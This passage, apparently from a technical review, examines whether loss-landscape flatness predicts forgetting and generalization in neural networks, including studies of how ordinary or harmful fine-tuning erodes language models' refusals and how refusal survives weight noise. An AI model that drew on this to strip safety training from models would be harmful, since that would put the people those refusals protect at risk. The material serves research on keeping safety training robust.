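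The formula assumes that the old loss has almost no slope at the start. If the slope along the update is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, the slope contributes more to the change in the old loss than the curvature does until the weights have moved 0.2. If the slope is downhill, fine-tuning at first improves the old behavior. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that pretrained models are not at true minima and that their Hessians probably have some negative eigenvalues.

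The formula also assumes that the weights move only a short distance, over which H stays roughly constant. But fine-tuning can change the curvature. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples made the loss around refusals sharper again. The formula can overestimate or underestimate the damage, though Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated it in small language models.

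We cannot tell from the rise in loss, even when it is estimated accurately, whether the network has lost what it needs for the old behavior. Guo and colleagues decoded the internal state of a fine-tuned model, layer by layer, into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. The refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher. Starting the model's answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut its rate of harmful compliance by 50% without changing the weights, so at least some of the lost refusals had been outweighed rather than erased.

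### Why random updates should be harmless

Suppose an update has length r and points in a random direction. No direction is special, so on average each of the n eigenvectors of H receives an equal share, r²/n, of the squared length. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ then contributes ½λᵢr²/n to the rise in loss, and adding up all the contributions gives the formula used earlier to compare behaviors A and B:

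expected rise = (r²/2n) · tr(H)

Springer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of d perpendicular directions, a random update to n parameters puts about d/n of its squared length into those directions. The chance that the share differs much from d/n falls exponentially as d grows.

This protection is very large in a model with 7.6 billion weights. If the old loss has a curvature of 100 along 1,000 directions and none along the rest, an update of length 0.1 along one of the curved directions raises the loss by 0.5. A random update of the same length raises it by about 0.00000007, which is 7.6 million times less.

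If fine-tuning behaved like this, average sharpness would be the right measure of persistence. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* explicitly makes this assumption. If the update is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the trace should track forgetting better than the largest eigenvalue does.

The protection depends on holding the total length of the noise fixed. If the noise on each weight has a fixed size instead, its total length is greater in a larger model, which cancels the protection.

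Noise can also accumulate over a long training run. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 school mathematics problems. Its score on them rose and then fell. They explain this with a mathematical model in which a few sharply curved directions bring quick gains while noise slowly builds up along many flat ones. In their equations, with small steps, the noise eventually raises the loss by about the same amount along each direction, sharp or flat, because the weights wander farther where the curvature is lower. The flat directions can then account for most of the increase in loss because there are so many of them. The experiment tested the task being trained, not an older ability, but it is a reason not to assume that drift along flat directions is harmless.

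### Real updates find the sharp directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how far real updates depart from random ones. They rewrote the quadratic formula as

rise ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · tr(H)/n

where α is the directional sharpness divided by the average curvature, tr(H)/n. A random update has an α of 1 on average. In their experiments α was around 1,000 during the first 80 steps of training on a new task. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the updates lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions.

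Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment between the new task's gradient and the high-curvature directions of the old loss to the weights that the old task leaves behind. Training tends to produce weight matrices that amplify a few directions and suppress the others. Both the curvature of the old loss and the gradient of the new one are computed by passing signals through these matrices, so both are concentrated in the same small part of weight space. Similarity between the tasks does not fully explain the alignment, which also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, and when the new task was the old one with randomly rotated inputs.

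They proved a version of this for the first step of new training in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. The effect is minimal with one matrix and rises sharply with two. An existing method removes part of the shared component from each update, and they extended it to also remove the part that arises in the backward pass, where the network computes its gradients. This reduced forgetting by a further 8.1%, which suggests that the alignment contributes to it.

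Chen and colleagues argue instead that benign fine-tuning should harm existing abilities less than random noise does, because it is meant to improve the model. Their measurements contradict this for weight changes of equal size. Adding noise of 0.005 to each weight of a 127-million-weight language model raised its loss on the original text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on a different collection of web text raised that loss to 3.51, though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Per unit of squared distance, fine-tuning increased the loss well over 100,000 times as much as noise did.

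### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues also reject the random-update argument for safety training. They cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and others in which changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety while changing a random 3% had little effect. Their explanation differs from that of Peng and colleagues in that they argue an update can start out almost perpendicular to every sensitive direction and still bend into them.

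Their analysis uses gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps. Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and K is the Hessian of that loss. F is the Fisher matrix of one alignment skill, such as refusal. The sensitive directions are the d leading eigenvectors of F, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

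- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step barely touches the sensitive directions.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PKg‖ ≥ γ, so the path of fine-tuning bends toward the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, after weighting by their curvature.

The weights move with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Kg, so the path accelerates by Kg. After a short time t, the displacement is

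Δ(t) ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Kg

Initial orthogonality nearly removes the first term from the sensitive directions, but curvature coupling keeps the second one there. The curvature-weighted drift into the sensitive directions is therefore at least about γt²/2. The damage is half the square of this drift, or γ²t⁴/8, so it grows with the fourth power of training time. (The paper's headline formula also multiplies by λ, but γ already includes the curvature, and the proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴.)

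Two weights, x and y, are enough to reproduce this. Both start at zero, the old loss is 50x², and the fine-tuning loss is xy − y. At first the gradient moves only y, which doesn't affect the old loss. But the slope of the fine-tuning loss along x equals y, so as y grows, training moves x away from zero. The table compares this with an update that moves directly along x at the same initial speed.

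| Training time | Rise in old loss, direct update | Rise in old loss, bending update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.33 |

Doubling the time multiplies the damage by 4 for the direct update and by about 16 for the bending one. The fourth-power law describes damage that starts very slowly and then accelerates, which fits reports of models that seem stable for a while and then fail suddenly. Direct overlap, which Springer and colleagues treat as a separate and simpler case, can explain a collapse within five steps at least as easily as the fourth-power law can.

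The proof of the law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ at the small t for which the law is stated. A change to the example shows why this matters. Suppose the old loss is 50(x + y²/2)² instead. It has the same curvature at the start, and all three parts of the condition still hold, but the floor of the valley now curves the same way as the path of fine-tuning. At time 0.4 the rise is 0.0005 instead of 0.33. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training and requires the coupling to be strong compared with the rotation, but that version subtracts the same error term. The condition makes drift along the initially sensitive directions very likely, but whether the drift does damage depends on how those directions change during fine-tuning.

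### The assumption of an optimal starting model

The main theorems assume that the starting model is optimal for every alignment skill, meaning that it gives each possible response the same probability as the ideal distribution for that skill. This makes the slope of every behavior loss zero and the Fisher matrix F equal to the Hessian, so F gives the true curvature.

No released model meets this standard. The two models that Springer and colleagues tested came close in one respect, with average harmfulness scores of 1.24 and 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 before fine-tuning. But a model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still be far from matching an ideal distribution over whole responses. A minimum of the overall training loss also need not be a minimum of the loss on refusals.

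The paper describes the assumption as stronger than necessary and gives a weaker one in an appendix. The weaker assumption is that the damage from any small update Δ is at least ½ΔᵀFΔ − C‖Δ‖³ for some constant C. This no longer requires a perfect match, but it still rules out any slope because it must hold in every direction. If there were a slope, a small step downhill would improve the skill by an amount proportional to the length of the step, which would violate the inequality.

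If the skill's loss has a slope when fine-tuning starts, the damage can at first grow in proportion to training time, which for short runs is much faster than the fourth power. Fine-tuning could also improve the skill at first. The fourth-power law may therefore describe only part of the damage, a part that is hard to see early in a real run.

### Tests of the theory

Springer and colleagues tested low-rank sensitivity by computing gradients on 100 safe responses and estimating a Fisher matrix for each block of weights. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, partly because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues and each matrix had 4,096 dimensions. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is more informative because they used the same number of examples, 100, for refusals and for science questions. They found that the single sharpest direction accounted for more of the curvature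 for refusals than for science questions. They also estimated an effective rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions, so both behaviors depend on few directions, with refusals depending on somewhat fewer.

In the other test, Springer and colleagues examined whether overlap with the sensitive directions identifies harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and had another language model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests. For each run, they compressed Δ and F by random projection and computed an Overlap Score, ΔᵀFΔ, which is twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts.

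When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the Overlap Score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. Bad medical advice, for example, had an overlap similar to that of openly harmful data. The score failed most clearly on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples, but the Overlap Score did not clearly distinguish them from benign data. It also showed no clear relation to harm under LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

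Like directional sharpness, the score can only be calculated from the finished update, which limits its use as a forecast. It also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so part of its success may come from some datasets moving the weights farther than others.

Neither experiment measured curvature coupling or the growth of damage over time, the parts of the theory that distinguish it from the ordinary quadratic formula. Springer and colleagues think the second-order calculation takes too much compute. However, two gradients are enough to approximate the product Kg alone, one at the starting weights and one a small step away, so a test on small models looks feasible.

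The evidence is mixed on whether initial orthogonality protects safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on examples with little conflict and on random ones, and all three did comparable damage. Low initial conflict therefore gave no protection, as the theory would predict. But in the Alpaca results for Llama, choosing examples by their gradients made a large difference.

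### A guarantee from randomized smoothing

Everything so far relies on approximations near the starting point. Chen and colleagues instead derive a guarantee that holds for any update, including a deliberately harmful one, using a technique called randomized smoothing. Let S(w) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and let S̄(w) be its average when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then

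S̄(w + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(w)) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of safe and unsafe weights. The noisy copies of the model form a cloud around w, and in the worst case a flat boundary perpendicular to the update separates the safe models from the unsafe ones. If 90% of the cloud is on the safe side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the center. An update of length σ straight toward the boundary leaves the center 0.28σ away from it, with 61% of the cloud still safe.

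Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a noisy safety score of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7.6 billion weights.

| Length of the update | Guaranteed noisy safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

These lengths are tiny for a model of this size. Changing every weight by 0.00001 gives an update of length 0.87. One run on the Alpaca dataset moved the model by 3.14, and ten steps on harmful data moved it by 0.071. The guaranteed score is almost zero for both. To guarantee a score of 0.61 after the Alpaca run, the model would have to still score 0.9 under about a thousand times as much noise. An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, which would still guarantee a score of only 0.14 after the ten steps.

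The bound is this weak because it has to cover the worst direction. The noise has a length of about 260, but it does little damage because almost all of that length falls in harmless directions. Chen and colleagues recognize that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it can safely move the weights much farther than the bound allows because it does not follow the worst direction. That may be true of many runs, but the theorem does not prove it.

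The guarantee also covers only the average score over noisy copies, so the fine-tuned model itself could score lower. Chen and colleagues add a bound for a single noisy copy, but it holds only if the score changes gradually with the weights, and a score made up of pass-or-fail judgments changes in jumps.

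## Does measured flatness rank trained models correctly?

Theory alone can't settle whether flatness is useful for comparing real networks, so a more direct test is to train many networks, measure how sharp each one is, and check whether the flatter ones do better. Most of these studies measure performance on new data, though a few test whether older abilities survive fine-tuning.

### Rank correlation and its confounders

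These studies usually report Spearman's rank correlation. Order m networks from flattest to sharpest, order them again by the outcome, and let d be the difference between a network's two positions. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If flatter models generalize better, sharpness should correlate positively with the generalization gap and negatively with test accuracy.

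A developer can use a correlation between sharpness and an outcome to forecast that outcome without knowing why the two are correlated. But the correlation can vanish or reverse when the networks differ in some new way, which is especially likely if it comes from a confounder, something that affects both sharpness and the outcome. The most likely confounders are the loss, the size of the weights, the size of the model and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).

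Loss matters because confidence alone lowers curvature. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the last layer of an image network. On one example, the trace of the Hessian over that layer's weights is

‖h‖² · Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where h is the list of features entering the layer and pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9, which makes the sum 0.18. Doubling all the weights in the layer raises that probability to about 0.99 and lowers the sum to 0.024. The network still picks the same class for every input, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its trace on this example is 7.5 times lower.

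Unlike the rescaling Dinh and colleagues used, this change alters the network's probabilities, so a scale-adjusted measure does not remove its effect. Multiplying the curvature by the squared weights still leaves the more confident network 1.9 times flatter. Any training setting that makes a network more confident can therefore make it look flatter. Comparing only networks with the same loss removes much of this effect but not the other confounders.

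### Early studies of image classifiers

The modern debate began with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2017), which compared networks trained on small batches, of roughly 32 to 512 examples per step, with networks trained on much larger ones. The large-batch networks generalized worse and tended to end in sharper minima. Because batch size affected both outcomes, the experiment could not show whether sharpness caused the worse generalization.

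Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested the link on a far larger scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard design for images, systematically varying the usual training settings. They then compared more than 40 proposed measures of generalization, looking for ones causally related to it. They reported that some measures failed surprisingly and others showed promise.

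Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, cite this study as evidence that sharpness-based measures have the highest correlation with generalization. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects to the averages used to rank such measures, because a measure can correctly predict the effects of batch size, width and depth, always predict the wrong direction for the effect of weight decay, and still have a good average.

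*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* looked beyond average performance by evaluating 24 measures across many experimental conditions, or environments, in 1.6 million ranking comparisons. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Some measures performed well in about 90% of environments on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, but none was robust across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Even if sharpness predicts generalization better than other measures on average, it may still fail completely for a particular change in training.

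In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers, the design that language models use, and to fine-tuned models. Scale-adjusted sharpness did not correlate well with generalization but did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. A higher learning rate improved generalization in some setups and hurt it in others. In several cases, contrary to the flatness hypothesis, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

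### A newer measure for image networks

Taleghani and colleagues built a measure from their formula by weighting each class's curvature by the squared length of its weight vector wₖ:

κ = ‖h‖² · Σ ‖wₖ‖² pₖ(1 − pₖ)

In one study, researchers took ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained 84 copies of it on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. Their flatness measure, which is higher for sharper networks, correlated with the generalization gap at 0.76. A straight line explained only about a third of the variation in the gap, so the measure was better at ordering the networks than at predicting the size of their gaps.

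The optimizer probably accounts for some of this correlation. Networks trained with SGD with momentum were flatter and had a smaller gap than those trained with AdamW at every learning rate tested, so any quantity that separates the two optimizers would correlate with the gap to some extent. The correlation also depended on the architecture, falling to 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16.

In another experiment, Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates, sometimes keeping the earlier layers frozen. Sharpness at the end of fine-tuning had a rank correlation of −0.68 with test accuracy. This is fairly strong and in the expected direction, but it pools very different ways of fine-tuning. Networks with frozen layers were the sharpest, at about 15,000. Taleghani and colleagues explain that the last layer needs large weights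 to compensate for features that cannot adapt to the new task. Poorly matched features would probably also reduce accuracy, so they could produce the correlation even if flatness had no direct effect.

Training time raises a similar problem. In 40 further runs, stopping when the validation loss stopped improving took an average of 40 epochs (passes through the data) and gave an accuracy of 79.7% and a sharpness of 454. Taleghani and colleagues compared this with a rule to stop once sharpness had stabilized, which gave an accuracy of 81.6% and a sharpness of 273. But sharpness never stabilized enough to trigger the rule, so all the runs using it continued to the limit of 100 epochs. The comparison shows that longer training produced flatter and more accurate networks, but it doesn't show that flatness is a good signal for when to stop.

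The measure also has a flaw like the one Opazo found in an earlier proxy, because it leaves out the terms that pair different classes. Two classifiers of the kind Opazo used, one with weights 1 and −1 and the other with weights 11 and 9, give the same outputs, but κ is 101 times as high for the second on every input.

### Regularized networks can be sharper and better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) studied the effect of regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) by training image networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and SAM. To guard against the rescaling objection, they used two scale-adjusted measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, alongside a simpler test that perturbs the weights at random.

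The regularized networks were often sharper than the unregularized ones, yet they generalized better and tended to be better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. Even SAM often produced sharper networks by these measures.

Among the unregularized networks, the flatter ones had smaller generalization gaps, but networks trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such trend. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

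Taleghani and colleagues give a clear example, although they present it as support for their measure. They trained 20 networks under each of four augmentation schemes.

| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Sharpness κ | Correlation between sharpness and gap within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Cropping and flipping | 82.1% | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 4.69 | 0.70 |
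| Mixup | 80.6% | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Within every group, the sharper networks had larger gaps. But all three augmented groups were both sharper and 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the group without augmentation. Accuracy within a group had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Sharpness could therefore help rank networks with similar accuracy, but it was misleading about whether to use augmentation, which affected accuracy most.

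One likely reason is that augmentation made the networks less confident. It makes the training data harder to fit, and Mixup in particular blends images and their labels, so the networks may have given less extreme probabilities. By the formula for κ, this would make the networks sharper.

Mason-Williams and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a sharp minimum can reflect a more complex function that needs more precise weights. When they tightened the boundary between two classes in a small classification task, networks could still classify every point correctly, but their minima became sharper. The sharpness reflected the difficulty of the task, not memorization. This explanation is less clearly true of large image networks, where nobody can directly measure the complexity of the learned function.

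### More training data can reverse the trend

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) varies the amount of training data. A network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset also fits any 600 of them, so it is a valid solution to the smaller problem and can be compared on equal terms with a network trained on only those 600.

They compared the volumes of the basins around trained networks, counting weights as inside a basin if the training loss stayed below 0.1. From each network, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r to the basin's edge. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. A basin that is twice as wide in every direction has 2ⁿ times the volume, so small differences in flatness become enormous differences in volume. To reduce the rescaling problem, they scaled each random direction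 to match the size of the weights.

The network trained on the small dataset had a much larger basin, measured on that dataset, than the network trained on all the data, but it generalized far worse. The same happened on CIFAR-10. But in two smaller tasks, including modular arithmetic, the networks trained on less data sometimes had smaller basins.

When Fan and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and varied the batch size, networks with larger basins were more accurate, much as Keskar and colleagues had found. Adding mislabeled images also fit this pattern, shrinking the basin and lowering accuracy. Correct and mislabeled examples can therefore both sharpen a network, since each adds a constraint that the weights must satisfy, but correct examples raise accuracy while mislabeled ones lower it. We can't tell from sharpness alone which kind of example caused it.

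Comparisons of safety training could be similarly ambiguous. If one model learned to refuse from many varied examples and another from a few similar ones, the first could be sharper on the examples they share and still refuse more reliably on new requests. Fan and colleagues did not test refusals, but their result is a reason to compare flatness only between models with similar training data.

The measures also give conflicting results on grokking. Fan and colleagues found that networks learning modular arithmetic moved steadily from a large basin to a small one as they began to generalize. Cullen and colleagues described the same kind of transition as a move to a lower learning coefficient, and so to a larger volume. Both results can be true, because the coefficient describes the limit of zero excess loss, while Fan and colleagues fixed a loss threshold and counted only weights they could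 reach in a straight line. But whether a researcher concludes that generalizing solutions are flat could depend on which measure they choose.

### Language models with the same pretraining loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared language models with equal pre-training loss, which avoided the most obvious confounder. They produced these models on simplified datasets by training for longer after the loss had stopped improving, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. The flatter models did better on later tasks. They attributed this to the optimizer's tendency to keep moving toward flatter solutions even when the loss no longer changes.

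This is good evidence that pretraining loss leaves out something important, but weaker evidence that the missing factor is flatness, because each method also changed the training time, model size or optimizer.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) asked whether flatness could help choose between language models for four commercial tasks (security, leasing, customer support and document writing). An automatic evaluation designed with each customer scored the models' answers. They measured flatness as the Fisher trace divided by the number of weights, estimated from only 64 sampled tokens per model.

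The first measurements covered nine models before fine-tuning: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Flatness looked like an excellent predictor of quality, with a rank correlation of −0.90 for the Fisher trace, compared with −0.35 for loss. Loss predicted quality poorly across the two families because, on some tasks, Llama models reached a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. The Fisher trace placed both families on a single trend.

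But the trace also had a correlation of −0.95 with the number of weights, and larger models generally scored better. To control for model size, O'Neill and colleagues removed the part of both the trace and the score that size could predict. The correlation between the remainders was only about −0.15.

Dividing the trace by the number of weights creates some of this dependence on model size. If a model with 0.6 billion weights and one with 32 billion have the same total trace, the larger one appears 53 times flatter per weight. The study compared nine models, and ranking them by size gave almost the same order as ranking them by trace, so it could not show whether flatness had any small effect of its own.

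### Fine-tuned models at matched loss

O'Neill and colleagues then held model size fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the four tasks with different learning rates and batch sizes, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They excluded four of the 224 runs, which had diverged and produced text without stopping. They standardized the results for each task before pooling them, so that differences in task difficulty would not produce a correlation.

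Runs with lower loss on test examples tended to have higher quality for both models and both methods, with correlations ranging from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. The Fisher trace was a weaker predictor in all four groups, and for full fine-tuning of Llama, sharper models scored higher, the opposite of the expected result. The trace did fall, as expected, when the learning rate was high relative to the batch size. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that flatness does not reliably rank models with matched loss.

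Their pooled correlations, however, include runs with different losses, so they don't quite test that claim. A closer test compares pairs of runs on the same task whose losses differ by less than 0.01. In those pairs, the flatter model scored higher 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the group. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that pooling hid part of the effect, but they still consider the effect weak.

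The strongest of these results came from full fine-tuning of Qwen, where the flatter model won 17 of 22 pairs. The reported p-value of about 0.008 overstates the evidence, because it treats the pairs as independent and because this is the best of several results. The group had only 32 runs, and 22 separate pairs would need 44, so some runs must appear in more than one pair. The data are consistent with a modest benefit from flatness when losses are nearly equal, or with no benefit.

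Measurement error could also hide a real effect. Each trace came from just four positions in each of 16 examples, and each quality score came from 200 answers, so both contain some noise. For the LoRA runs, the trace covered only the small set of added weights.

The setup also favored loss unusually strongly, because the developers of the training data had revised each example until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the models. A model that gives those examples a high probability is therefore likely to produce answers that pass. Loss might be less informative on ordinary data, which mixes good and bad examples. Even so, a developer choosing a learning rate or batch size for tasks like these has little reason to measure flatness when the loss is available and predicts better.

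### Retained instruction following

O'Neill and colleagues got more encouraging results when they measured what the models had kept. They used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions, such as requirements on length or format. Fine-tuning had not targeted this ability, so the score measures persistence.

They compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. Unlike AdamW, Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally strong in every direction it uses. They fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B once with each optimizer on each of the four tasks, choosing the learning rate that gave the lowest validation loss.

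Across the eight resulting models, the Fisher trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the IFEval score, compared with −0.36 for loss. On every task, the model trained with Muon was flatter, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and followed instructions better. It scored 0.09 higher on IFEval on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance on the fine-tuning tasks was about equal.

Eight models are too few to support much confidence in these numbers. Even if all eight were independent, the correlation would need an absolute value of at least 0.738 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. They are not independent, because each task appears twice. It is safer to treat them as four pairs. The flatter model retained more in all four, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if flatness had nothing to do with retention. The apparent advantage of flatness over loss is even less certain.

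The larger problem is that the optimizer could have caused both results. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and the software that O'Neill and colleagues used rescales Muon's updates to about the same size as Adam's, so Muon probably moved the weights a shorter distance. According to the quadratic formula, forgetting grows with the square of that distance, so the shorter distance alone could explain the better retention. Reporting how far each run moved the weights would help separate this explanation from flatness.

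Another problem is that O'Neill and colleagues used the trace to measure the flatness of the new task's loss after fine-tuning, while the quadratic formula for forgetting depends on the flatness of the old behavior's loss before fine-tuning. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* came closer to the formula by using the flatness of the older task. The correlation with IFEval may still be useful for choosing between finished models, but a developer could not use it before release to predict which abilities are likely to survive.

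A separate experiment with one to eight epochs of fine-tuning gave a weaker result. At a fixed loss, flatter models did slightly better on IFEval, which measured the old ability, with a correlation of −0.19 between the trace and the score. They did somewhat worse on the task they had just learned, where the correlation was 0.34.

Training time could contribute to both correlations. Extra epochs often reduced IFEval scores sharply. When O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen on customer support, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Stopping after about two epochs would have prevented much of that drop, with no need to measure flatness.

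### Flatness as one feature among many

A forecast can also combine flatness with other measurements. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts the result of a fine-tuning run before the full run is carried out. They collected over 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different datasets and training settings, and recorded each model's final accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

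The system uses 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size and share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a trial of 100 training steps. They include the slope and variability of the loss, the size of the gradients, and a flatness probe, which is a noise test of the fine-tuning loss at the end of the trial. A gradient-boosted decision tree model combines the features into a predicted score.

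On 370 runs held back for testing, the predictions had a typical error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95% were within 3 points of the true score. Luo and colleagues used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features, and found that the two most important features were the stability of the loss and the flatness of the landscape.

That ranking shows that the predictor used flatness, but it might have predicted just as well without it. When two features carry similar information, SHAP can give substantial credit to both even if removing either one would make little difference. Luo and colleagues also selected features partly by whether their effect on predictions matched theory, so a flatness feature that behaved as expected was more likely to be included.

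Removing groups of features gives a rough limit on how much the probe could contribute.

| Features used for prediction | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| All ten features from the trial, including flatness | 3.38 |
| Slope of the loss during the trial | 3.33 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

Adding the trial's ten measurements to the dataset features cut the error by about 2 points, but only one of the ten was the flatness probe. The slope of the loss alone predicted slightly better than all ten together. The probe's contribution is unknown without a comparison to a version that uses every feature except flatness.

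The MMLU scores in this study are still relevant to persistence. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so a very low score probably reflects damage to what the model already knew. One failed run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The system had predicted a low score and attributed it partly to poor flatness, unstable loss and duplicated data.

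Luo and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings and cleaned the data, which raised the score to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the improvement does not show that low flatness contributed to the earlier, lower score.

The predictor also has to be retrained for each base model. The typical error was 5.02 points with 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Luo and colleagues attribute these larger errors to having fewer runs. They also warn that measurements from the trial depend on how each model trains, so a flatness value that accompanies success in one model may not do so in another.

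## What weight noise reveals about released language models

Researchers can add noise to the weights of a released language model and test each of its abilities separately. This requires no training, so it takes less compute than training many networks, and a developer could do it before releasing a model.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how well refusals survive weight noise in four open chat models: LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2. They shifted each model's weights in random directions, scaled so that a step of 0.5 changed every layer by half its norm. At points along each direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful.

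In all four models, the rate of harmful responses hardly changed near the original weights, then rose almost vertically at some distance from them. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. Their score for comparing models, VISAGE, averages how far the rate lies below 100% over steps from −0.5 to 0.5. It leaves out points where the rate is exactly 100%, so it measures the basin's depth more than its width. A basin that ends at 0.1 and one that ends at 0.4 would both score 100 if the model refused every harmful request inside the basin and none outside it.

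They then fine-tuned two of the models on small sets of harmful examples and tested them on 520 requests.

| | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score before fine-tuning | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Harmful responses before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 harmful examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

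The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. But with only two models, a score unrelated to safety would rank them correctly half the time. The harmful response rate before fine-tuning predicts the same order without any weight noise. The differences in safety between the models are also small compared with the effect of fine-tuning, since ten examples eliminated most refusals in both. Elsewhere the paper gives Vicuna's score as 77.37, which reduces the difference between the two models' scores by a third.

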